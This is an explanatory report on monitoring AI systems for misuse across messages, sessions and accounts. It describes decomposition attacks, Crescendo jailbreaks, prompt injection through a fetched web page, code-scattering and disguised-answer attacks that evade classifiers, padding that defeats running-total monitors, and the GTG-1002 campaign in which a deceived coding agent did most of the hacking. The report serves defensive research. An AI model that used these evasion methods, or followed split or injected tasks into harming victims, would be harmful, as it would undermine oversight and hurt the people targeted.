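# Contextual monitoring of AI systems for security: interpreting behaviour over time

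## What is contextual monitoring, and how does it differ from keeping logs?

Contextual monitoring is a way of watching AI systems in use for signs of misuse or attack. A person or a program judges each event together with what came before it, who caused it and what followed. The event may be a question to a chatbot, or a command from an AI agent, which is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that most large language model services use a simpler defence, which judges only the current request.

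Suppose the log of an AI coding assistant holds five requests from one afternoon:

1. List every machine that answers on this network.
2. Write a script that checks which of these usernames and passwords still work.
3. Find the database that holds the customer records.
4. Compress this folder and split it into small files.
5. Upload the files to this outside server.

A system administrator might ask for any of these on an ordinary day. Had five administrators asked for one each, nobody would need to look further. But one account sent all five, in this order, and in this order they are the steps of a data theft. (They are also the steps of an authorised rehearsal of one, which companies pay security testers to carry out, so the pattern is grounds for a closer look and no more.)

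Attackers have already carried out what researchers call decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target thirty victims around the world. An outside program split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, such as mapping a system or validating credentials. Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

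### Recording, interpreting and acting

Recording events, interpreting them and acting on them are separate jobs, and an organisation can do the first without the other two. The log in the example held every request, with its time and account, and an investigator could have read it back months later. But nobody had compared the entries with one another or decided what to do about them.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary standard, requires logging but only recommends contextual monitoring. Under its principle on monitoring, organisations that deploy an AI system "shall" log system and user actions. They "should" analyse those logs for anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour over time, and "should" watch for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security. The Code defines "shall" as a requirement and "should" as a recommendation,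 so a company can meet every requirement of that principle without analysing its logs.

Microsoft does all three jobs when it watches for abuse of the OpenAI models it hosts on its Azure cloud. Classifiers, which sort text into categories, assign a severity level to harmful content in prompts and answers. Algorithms then look for patterns in a customer's use, such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. When the patterns suggest abuse, AI models review a sample of the customer's prompts and answers by default, and authorised employees review more where necessary, according to Microsoft's data privacy documentation. The customer may then lose some or all of its access.

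Interpretation can be as simple as counting. OpenAI's *Safety checks* documentation describes how OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and sends an error and a warning email to an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds. If the requests continue past a stated time, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Because repetition triggers the penalty, even this simple procedure depends on some memory of earlier requests.

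What to do after detection is less settled than these procedures suggest. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects comments from participants in three workshops on monitoring that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025. One participant complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

Good interpretation still depends on what data someone chose to keep. Under agreements with some business customers, OpenAI retains none of their prompts or answers after processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, and concedes that some serious risks may become visible only across several. OpenAI is testing a system meant to find patterns across interactions without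 retaining their content. Anthropic instead requires business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

### The levels of context

The narrowest monitor reads a single message. It can catch an openly harmful request, and it has only the wording to go on.

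Checking the model's answer as well as the request shows whether the request succeeded. The same question may get a refusal or a page of working instructions, and an innocent-looking question may get an answer the model should not have given. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper on filters against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training), describes one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.

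A monitor that reads the whole conversation can see the order of the turns and where they are leading. In a post on its security blog, Microsoft gives the example of Crescendo, a jailbreak in which each step looks harmless until the conversation reaches forbidden output. To make this progression visible, the company recommends attaching the same stable identifier to every turn of a conversation, so that an analyst can review the outcome together with the turns that led to it.

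A user's account links conversations that the user started separately, perhaps weeks apart. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and for answers to interview questions. Many honest applicants do the same, so a reviewer who saw only one of those conversations would have had no reason to object. The provider could find the fraud only by looking at the combination of requests across many sequences of use.

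Monitoring a group of accounts extends the search to one person who uses several accounts, or to several people working together. This requires linkage, which is evidence that requests or accounts belong to the same actor. The login links requests within one account, but the defender has to infer links between accounts, for instance from similar requests, and an attacker can break those links by opening new accounts. Sun and colleagues found that a useful defence is possible when groups persist and the defender can recognise them, but that it fails when the attacker's groups are always new and look like everyone else's.

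An agent run is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one task done by an AI agent. It is last on the list, even though it usually involves far less traffic than a group of accounts, because it adds the system's own actions and the material it read to what people typed. Microsoft gives the example of an email agent that asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page with hidden instructions and passes the text back to the email agent, which trusts it and forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material an AI system reads, which the system then follows. Ordinary health monitoring would show no errors or failures, because every component worked, and the user's request was innocent. Detecting the attack requires a record of where each piece of text came from and what the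 agents did after reading it.

More context can also show that suspicious-looking activity is legitimate. *TwinGate* (2026), a paper on defences against decomposition attacks, cites earlier benchmarking in which stateless checks missed malicious intent spread over harmless-looking exchanges and also flagged legitimate work that was complex and took many steps. For example, a request to test a list of passwords looks less suspicious after twenty messages about a company's own migration to a new login system.

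### Who can see what

No single party sees all these levels. The three parties that matter most are the provider that runs the model, the company that builds a product on it, and the security team of the organisation whose staff use the product.

The provider has the widest view because it can compare different customers' accounts. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. But when a company builds a product on the model, all its users' requests may reach the provider under the company's single account. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that builders send a "safety identifier" with each request, a scrambled form of the username or email address that stays the same for each person. OpenAI can then block a single identifier after a clear violation, though it currently cannot unblock it.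 Without these identifiers, OpenAI is more likely to penalise the whole organisation.

The developer of a model is not always the company that runs it. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, does its own abuse monitoring there, and does not make customers' prompts or answers available to OpenAI. If someone sent half of a task through OpenAI's own service and half through Azure, each company would have only part of the evidence.

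The product builder sees less traffic but knows what the product is supposed to do and more about its users, such as when they signed up and perhaps what they pay for. It may have to set up its own monitoring of their behaviour. In 2025 Microsoft offered builders a dashboard that listed potentially abusive users, with an abuse score between 0 and 1 for each user and the trend of that score. To use it, builders had to send user identifiers with their requests and connect their own database to store the results. Microsoft advised them to check the scores against other signals before slowing down or suspending anyone's access.

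A security team inside an organisation has the advantage of being able to find out who works in which department, which files they should be opening, and whether somebody booked a security test for a given afternoon. It can read employees' conversations with an AI product only if the product exports them. OpenAI gives enterprise customers conversation logs through a compliance interface, which connects to tools for preventing data leaks and for legal discovery. The team cannot see conversations that employees have on personal accounts, a problem that participants raised in the workshops Rao and colleagues describe.

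In the example of the five requests, the provider might notice the same sequence coming from other accounts, and the security team could say whether the work was authorised. Each could interpret the requests better with the other's information, but sharing it is difficult. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work on two obstacles. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally pass on without consent, and a company may have promised its business customers privacy.

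### Stateless and stateful monitors

A stateless monitor scores each request or answer on its own, while a stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier events and uses it to judge the next one.

Suppose the five requests are scored for suspiciousness from 0 to 1 and get 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. A stateless monitor that blocks any request scoring above 0.8 lets all five through. A simple stateful monitor adds up the account's scores, which reach 1.2 after the question about customer records and 2.0 after the upload. If its alarm is set at 1.8, it goes off only at the upload. If the alarm is set at 1.0, it goes off two requests earlier, before the account has packed or sent any data, but it also goes off for more administrators who are just having a busy afternoon.

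Working systems apply the same idea in more elaborate ways. Brown and colleagues built a monitor in 2026 that groups similar requests from different accounts and adds up the highest suspicion scores in each group. Once there is enough evidence in a group, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

They compare it with what they call standard monitors, which read the current request along with the conversation so far. This gives a standard monitor context without a memory of its own, but it carries nothing over to the next conversation. Monitoring at the account level or above requires evidence to be stored between conversations, although the store can be small. The stateful defence that Brown and colleagues tested in 2025 kept only the prompts with the highest harm scores, at most thirty per user, from histories of up to 400 prompts.

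### Four measures of a monitor

A monitor's flag marks something as needing blocking or review. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 conversations, 100 harmful and 900 harmless, and flags 80 of the harmful ones and 45 of the harmless ones.

- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%.
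- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 80 out of 125, or 64%. It falls when harmful cases become rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.
- AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Unlike the first three measures, AUC does not depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold, so researchers use it to compare monitors before anyone has chosen one. When Brown and colleagues gave single prompts from decomposition attacks to Llama-Guard-3-8B, an off-the-shelf safety classifier, it reached an AUC of 0.60, meaning it ranked the harmful prompt above the harmless one in about six pairs out of ten.

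Percentages from different studies are comparable only if they count the same thing. In their 2026 experiments, Brown and colleagues counted an attack as caught if the monitor denied at least one of its harmful requests, and they calculated false positives over whole harmless conversations. A monitor that allows nineteen harmful requests and denies the twentieth would therefore have a recall of 100%, compared with 5% if recall were calculated per request. For this reason, they also measured time to detection, the number of turns an attacker completes before the monitor flags a harmful turn.

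## What misuse does a check of single messages miss?

A check of single messages misses misuse when the evidence lies outside the message being checked. There are five common places for it, and each has a harmless equivalent:

- The order of messages. A pupil sends an AI tutor an attempt at an exercise and then asks for the model answer. Another pupil asks for the model answer first and then sends an attempt, which may well be a copy. Both conversations contain the same two messages.
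- The combination of requests. Someone building a robot asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in separate chats, an example from Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*. The questions could come in any order, and the answers would still add up to one project.
- Several accounts. Four housemates each ask a chatbot for help with one part of a surprise party. The provider sees four strangers, one of whom wants a cake for thirty.
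- A tool's output. A cook asks an assistant to summarise a recipe page, and the summary ends by praising a brand of frying pan. The page contained a line telling AI tools to do this, and nothing in the cook's message explains it.
- A slow change of habit. A bookkeeper looks up three suppliers a day in January and forty a day in June. No single lookup is odd, and no week differs much from the week before. (She has taken over a colleague's work.)

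Real misuse often has more than one of these features. For instance, a campaign to copy a model by collecting its answers can spread ordinary questions across many accounts.

A check of single messages might still catch a jailbreak such as Crescendo, because the attack ends in an answer the model should never have given. A decomposition attack may produce no such answer, so the check can miss it. Sun and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of attack by whether any single answer is forbidden.

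### Why a better classifier does not settle it

In a decomposition attack, the requests together achieve a harmful goal although none does so alone. Sun and colleagues make this exact by listing the pieces that a task requires. Call the full set I, and call the pieces supplied by a complete answer to request B "Cap(B)". An attack with n requests succeeds when

Cap(B₁) ∪ Cap(B₂) ∪ … ∪ Cap(Bₙ) ⊇ I,

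that is, when the answers together contain every piece, while no single answer does. Sun and colleagues count a task only if the service refuses it when someone asks directly, and only if the attacker's own weaker model cannot finish it without the service. Each request must also be one that a stateless classifier should allow when it sees the request with no history.

If a hobbyist and an attacker send the same text, a classifier that checks each message on its own gives both the same score, however good it is, so the operator can only block both or neither.

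Blocking a few of these requests at random would rarely stop the attacker, even though the attacker needs every piece and the operator only has to withhold one. Sun and colleagues built 91 test tasks that needed about four pieces each on average, and they would accept blocking at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces. At that rate, an attacker who never retries still gets all four pieces 96% of the time (0.99⁴). To halve the attacker's chances, the operator would have to block about 16% of the honest requests.

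This argument covers only pieces that honest people also ask for. Real attackers may split a task less cleanly, in which case refusing single requests does some good. Liao and colleagues used a language model with its refusals removed to split each of 600 harmful aims into five neutral-sounding questions. They put the questions to eight other models and had the first model combine the answers. On average, the eight models refused 3% of the questions outright and 7% in part.

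DeepSeek's model refused most often, 11% of the time, and its combined answers were less useful for the harmful aims. GPT-5.2 gave the most partial refusals, 19%, yet its combined answers still compared well with those of other models. A partial refusal can leave enough in the answer to be useful. But four language models judged the answers, so the comparison shows which ones looked more useful, not whether anyone could have carried out the plans.

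Better models may make the problem worse. Liao and colleagues prove a bound on the chance R that answers to k permitted questions combine into something forbidden. R* is the same chance for an ideal model that has learned its training data perfectly, and Δ is the average gap between the real model's answers and the ideal ones, measured as a KL divergence (a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ). Then

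|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

With five questions, the two chances can differ by up to 22 percentage points if the gap is 0.02, but by at most 7 if it is 0.002. So as developers improve a model's answers to permitted questions, the risk can differ less from the level the training data supports. If the data lack what the harmful task requires, R* is low and the improvement doesn't create this kind of danger.

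OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case from October 2025 that closely resembles the definition, in which a Russian-speaking operator used ChatGPT to develop malware. The model refused direct requests for malicious content, so the operator asked for building blocks and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI calls some of the resulting code "not inherently malicious". But the operator used a small number of accounts and reworked the same code across conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing. The company disabled the accounts and shared technical indicators with industry partners.

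### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented case is a campaign in which attackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. Anthropic discovered it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes it as espionage against targets that included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

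The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The outside program split the work among separate instances of Claude. It also tracked each attack's progress and decided what came next, so the instance checking a password had no information about where the password came from. People stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

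Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Investigators found more signs when they compared sessions. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second, which no person could keep up by hand. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a reader. Work also resumed across sessions over several days without anyone having to reconstruct earlier work. From the pace, volume and pattern of activity, Anthropic concluded that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A reviewer could not have seen any of this in a single message, because measuring a rate requires counting activity over time, and recognising resumed work requires comparing at least two sessions.

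Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot work out how long the group operated before it was detected, but the confirmed break-ins suggest it had time to get into some of its targets first.

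### The study of 832 banned accounts

GTG-1002 also appears in a broader Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised the activity on each account and matched the attack techniques in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 tactics in the catalogue, from reconnaissance to damage.

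Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Security teams usually multiply such factors, but then a single zero makes the whole score zero. They added them instead to avoid overlooking cases where, for example, someone had built working malware but no victim was known.

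Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Malware development was the most common use, by 560 of the 832 users. Only 54 used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. The share of users with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see a shift towards work inside networks that attackers have already entered, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

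The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had more. The group stood out because its software joined the techniques into whole attacks that ran with little human help.

ATT&CK's identifiers cover individual techniques. An analyst can use them to record that someone scanned a network and stole passwords, but not that an AI agent chose to do one after the other, changed course when it met an obstacle and acted without human approval. Guru and colleagues want new categories for this behaviour, and Anthropic is discussing them with MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK. Counting techniques has much the same weakness as using a stateless monitor, because both assess each step separately and miss how the steps connect.

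Anthropic still checks single requests, and on its most capable models it blocks some of them, such as requests to develop ransomware. It is developing separate signals for agents that carry out many steps on their own.

### A campaign that lasted fifteen months

Misuse can also happen slowly, over many requests that each look ordinary. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts traced to Iran that had used ChatGPT to refine articles about the US-Iran war and draft emails offering them to editors. Freelance journalists ask for the same kinds of help every day. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 such articles under seven invented bylines, which about a dozen outlets had published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026. Seven authors who share an operator are hard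 to explain innocently, but a reviewer who sees only one request to polish an article can't tell much about whether its author exists.

Some of the evidence came from outside ChatGPT. Several of the invented journalists had social media accounts, and in at least one case the platform's transparency settings showed that the accounts were based in Iran.

OpenAI banned Russian accounts at the same time, and these fit the pattern less well. Their operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and only a minority of the work was fake material, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Some of the reports described the deception itself, such as impersonating a regional education authority in Peru, so a reviewer who read one of these might have understood a good deal from a single message. But the reports were not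 reliable evidence, because the operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI could not corroborate everything they wrote.

### What threat reports cannot show

These cases show that people do spread misuse over many messages, but not how often, because a company can only report the misuse it detected. To calculate the recall of its monitoring, it would need to know how many attackers it missed. The reports also give no false-positive rate. Guru and colleagues treat all 832 accounts as malicious and do not estimate how many honest security testers Anthropic banned by mistake.

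The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel the company has found. Guru and colleagues also selected their 832 accounts, taking those with enough detail to match against ATT&CK. This probably favours people who did a lot with Claude over people who asked for only one small piece.

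Each company sees mainly what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform" and that attackers may use different AI models at different stages. In the malware case, OpenAI could not verify what the operator did with the code. An attacker who divides the work between two providers may appear in neither company's report.

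## How can a monitor follow a conversation that changes gradually?

Within one conversation, the provider has all the messages in order and knows that they belong together, so it doesn't need to link accounts. But a user can steer a conversation towards a harmful goal in steps as small as those in an honest conversation, which makes the change hard to detect. Monitors that track such changes differ mainly in what they keep from earlier turns and whether they read the model's answers as well as the user's messages.

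### An answer and its request

The smallest step beyond checking single messages is to judge an answer together with the request that produced it. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers checked the two separately, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a forbidden question across computer code, a word or two in each function, and tells the model to reassemble and answer it, so the classifier that checks requests finds only code. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings, so that the text reaching the classifier that checks answers resembles a recipe.

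Such tricks usually make the model's answers worse. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that lowers accuracy even less.

Their replacement, an exchange classifier, checks the request first. It then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, each time along with the preceding conversation. Anthropic tested it by paying people to look for jailbreaks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

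The testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The new rate is about half the old one, but the improvement could be luck, because even at the old rate we would expect only about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts. Getting answers to all eight questions also took more work under the exchange classifier. The only jailbreak that succeeded took 100 hours, while the four that succeeded under the older system took an average of 27 hours each.

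The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair. Anthropic later put a much cheaper check in front of it, a linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to numbers that the model has already calculated while writing. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. This version cost 3.5% as much as the older pair, and in a month-long trial on real traffic it flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. (Experts outside the paid programme did break an intermediate version completely, with automated tools and a lot of effort.)

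All these tests used jailbreaks, so they show little about decomposition attacks.

### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor can follow a longer conversation by keeping a single number:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + s_t − k)

Here s_t is the suspicion score of message t, and S_t is the running total, which starts at 0. The allowance k is the score that an ordinary message might get. A message that scores above k raises the total, and one that scores below k lowers it. The total never falls below zero, so an attacker can't use a long innocent introduction to offset suspicious messages later.

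Suppose k is 0.2 and the alarm goes off at 0.7. Two conversations of five messages might go like this:

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, escalating conversation | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | **0.8** |
| Score, ordinary conversation | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The escalating conversation triggers the alarm at the fifth message, although every message scores below 0.7. The ordinary conversation never comes close to triggering it. Without the allowance, any conversation in which each message scored 0.2 would trigger the alarm at the fourth message.

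Averaging the scores instead would not work. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) proves this from the fact that a weighted average can never be higher than the highest score in it. The escalating conversation averages 0.36, and it could continue at 0.5 for another hundred messages without its average passing 0.5. The paper's formula adds the highest score to measures of how persistent the risk is and how many categories of risk appear. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. But the attacks were built from a collection of adversarial prompts, while the harmless conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real chats, so the formula may have been partly detecting differences between the two collections.

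The running total comes from factory quality control, where engineers call it CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to jailbreaks after converting each risk score r to log-odds, log(r/(1−r)). On this scale, a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 is slightly larger than a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, so near-certain signs of an attack carry more weight. The allowance is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. When the total enters a range just below the alarm level, SafeDream runs a further analysis to resolve the uncertainty early.

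*SafeDream* cites a proof that CUSUM detects a change as fast as possible for a given rate of false alarms. However, the proof assumes independent observations and a sudden switch from one known pattern to another. Messages in a conversation depend on one another, and an attacker who escalates slowly never makes a sudden switch.

An attacker can also pad the conversation with harmless messages. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes a harder kind of decomposition attack in which every second request is harmless and unrelated to the goal. If the person in the example above had put a message scoring 0 after each suspicious one, the running total would never have passed 0.3. The operator could lower k to counter this, but then the total would also climb towards the alarm level in ordinary conversations.

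A deeper problem is that the formula can only add up the scores it receives, and each message in a well-made decomposition attack should score low. A monitor has to read the messages together to find the connection between them.

### Reading the requests as a list

Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed a monitor of this kind in 2025, along with DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful tasks split into smaller ones. After each new message, a language model receives a list of everything the user has asked for so far. It estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the requests taken together are malicious. If the estimate is above a threshold, the monitor blocks the new request.

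Rereading all the user's requests whenever a new one arrives lets the monitor reassess earlier requests in light of the new one. A question about how banks confirm a customer's identity looks more suspicious once the same person asks how to copy a bank's website. But the amount of reading grows quickly. Over a conversation with 20 requests, the monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 requests. It also doesn't read the model's answers, so it can't tell whether the model has helped or refused.

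Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, compared this sequential monitor with one of their own. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the sequential monitor missed 83% of attacks and interrupted 10% of harmless conversations. With GPT-5.2, a bigger model, it missed only 41% of attacks but interrupted 35% of harmless conversations.

Part of that difference may come from the threshold. Shen and colleagues used 0.5 for every model, although a score of 0.5 can have different meanings for different models. An operator who adjusted the threshold for each model might get a better balance than either result suggests.

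### Carrying a memory forward

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, avoid the repeated reading by keeping a compressed memory of the conversation. They work at Highflame, the company developing the monitor, which handles each new message in three steps:

1. A small language model turns the message into a list of 1,024 numbers, giving more weight to words that matter for safety.
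2. A recurrent neural network, which is a network that feeds its own earlier state back into itself, combines this list with a hidden state of 2,048 numbers left over from the previous turn.
3. A classifier reads the new hidden state and the current message and calculates the probability of an attack.

The network updates each number in the hidden state in much the same way:

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

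The candidate is the network's estimate of what the number should be, based on the latest message, and z, between 0 and 1, sets how far to move towards it. If the old value is 0.6, the candidate 0.9 and z 0.25, the new value is 0.675. The network recalculates z at every turn. If it sets z near 0 for an irrelevant message, the memory barely changes, which could make padding less effective than it is against a running total. The classifier also reads the current message directly, so that it can catch an openly harmful request even when the memory has barely changed.

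Albrethsen and colleagues trained the system on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious, and tested it on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. It had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86%, which implies it flagged about 28 of the harmless conversations, or 3.5%. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.84. They also tried nine other systems, including commercial products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the best of these scored 0.67.

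DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per message. It is hard to say how much faster this is than a large guard model such as Granite Guardian, because Albrethsen and colleagues give Granite Guardian's time as 125 milliseconds in one place and 1,430 in another.

Giving the other models more context did not help. Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, had an F1 score of 0.51 when it read only the last five turns and 0.42 when it read the whole conversation. GPT-5 Nano fell from 0.65 to 0.58, and two more models did the same or slightly worse. Albrethsen and colleagues think that the harmless part of a long conversation dilutes the evidence. But an attacker can get around a short window by spreading the steps further apart than the window reaches.

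On average, DeepContext flagged an attack after 4.24 turns, and the attacks typically lasted seven. This average covers only the attacks it caught, and it doesn't show whether the model had already given away something dangerous before the flag. A classifier that catches only blatant attacks can have an even lower average. Qwen3Guard, for example, averaged 3.12 turns but missed almost two-thirds of the attacks.

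### Stopping at the answer that completes the harm

Shen and colleagues built their monitor, TurnGate, around this question of timing. It reads each answer before the user does, along with the whole conversation so far, and either passes or blocks it. The ideal moment to block is the first answer that would give the user enough to carry out the harmful goal:

t* = the first turn t at which Suff(x_t, g) = 1

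In this formula, x_t is the conversation up to and including the pending answer, g is the harmful goal, and Suff equals 1 if a capable person could achieve g with that information. A harmless conversation never reaches t*. The value of t* depends on the answers as well as the questions, because a vague answer may leave the user without the information they need.

TurnGate isn't given g in use, so it has to learn to locate the turning point from examples. Shen and colleagues created these with a program that plays the attacker. The program asks a model a question, chooses its next question based on the answer, and backs up to try another route when it gets stuck. After each answer, a language model judges whether the goal is within reach. If it is, the attack ends and that turn is labelled t*.

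The dataset for TurnGate contains 16,000 generated conversations, 20 for each of 400 harmful and 400 harmless goals in chemistry and cybersecurity. The harmless goals use much of the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones, so TurnGate can't do well by flagging alarming words.

Qwen3-4B was trained first on labelled turns and then with rewards and penalties. This second stage rewarded the model for letting through answers before t* and for blocking exactly at t*. It penalised the model for missing t*, interrupting a harmless conversation or blocking an attack too early. The penalty for blocking too early was smaller the closer the block was to t*.

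The test results show how differently monitors can fail:

| Monitor | Blocked at t* | Blocked earlier | Missed | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41% | 41% | 18% | 17% |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 29% | 30% | 41% | 35% |
| Sequential monitor, Qwen3-4B | 8% | 9% | 83% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 asked to classify each exchange | 14% | 7% | 79% | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-conversation labels | 28% | 63% | 9% | 39% |
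| Llama Guard 3 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% |

The monitor trained on whole-conversation labels missed the fewest attacks, but it usually blocked them too soon. Harmful conversations in its training data were labelled as harmful from the first question, so it learned to treat innocent openings as part of an attack. Cunningham and colleagues faced the same problem within a single answer, which may begin harmlessly and turn dangerous halfway through. They changed their probe's training so that it was not penalised for rating the opening as harmless.

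Stopping an attacker early does no harm in itself, but a monitor that does so will probably stop honest people too, because before t* an honest person might have had the same conversation. If the monitor stops the attacker late, the attacker already has the answer.

TurnGate missed 18% of attacks, down from 38% after its first stage of training. This was a real improvement, because the share of harmless conversations interrupted barely changed. Shen and colleagues say the rewards and penalties improved TurnGate by making its timing more accurate, but that explains only about a third of the gain. Blocks at exactly t* rose from 34% to 41%, while early blocks rose from 28% to 41%.

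It is also unclear how much TurnGate gains from reading the answers. When GPT-5.2 classified each exchange, including the answer, it missed almost twice as many attacks as when it was a sequential monitor, which reads only requests. But the instructions also differed, covering the current exchange in the first set-up and the requests as a whole in the second, and this may have mattered more than whether GPT-5.2 read the answers.

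### How early a warning can come

If attackers steer conversations in a recognisable way, a monitor might not have to wait for t*. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, looked for such patterns in the "shape" of a conversation. They turned each message into a point in a space where similar messages lie close together, so a conversation becomes a path. They then measured features such as the path's length and directness. A path that covers 10 units and ends 4 units from where it began has a directness of 0.4.

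They ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four models, with a limit of eight turns, and about 70% succeeded. A simple classifier separated successful attacks from failed ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.99), but it was effectively just counting turns. Every failed attack ran to the eighth turn, while successful ones stopped as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average.

When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations with at least six turns, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61. They calculate that length accounted for about 95% of the original separation, assuming length and shape provide independent evidence.

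The signal that remains is weak. Because all the conversations were attacks, the study shows that the opening turns hold some information about which attacks will succeed, but not that they distinguish an attacker from somebody with an honest interest in the subject, which is what a monitor has to do. The fair comparison also included only about 640 of the roughly 5,200 successful attacks, because the rest were too short.

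The warning about length also applies to the DeepContext test, in which the attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations a median of four. A network with a memory can learn to count turns as well as follow intentions. Testing it on attacks and harmless conversations of equal length would show how much of its score depends on counting.

### Harmless conversations that escalate

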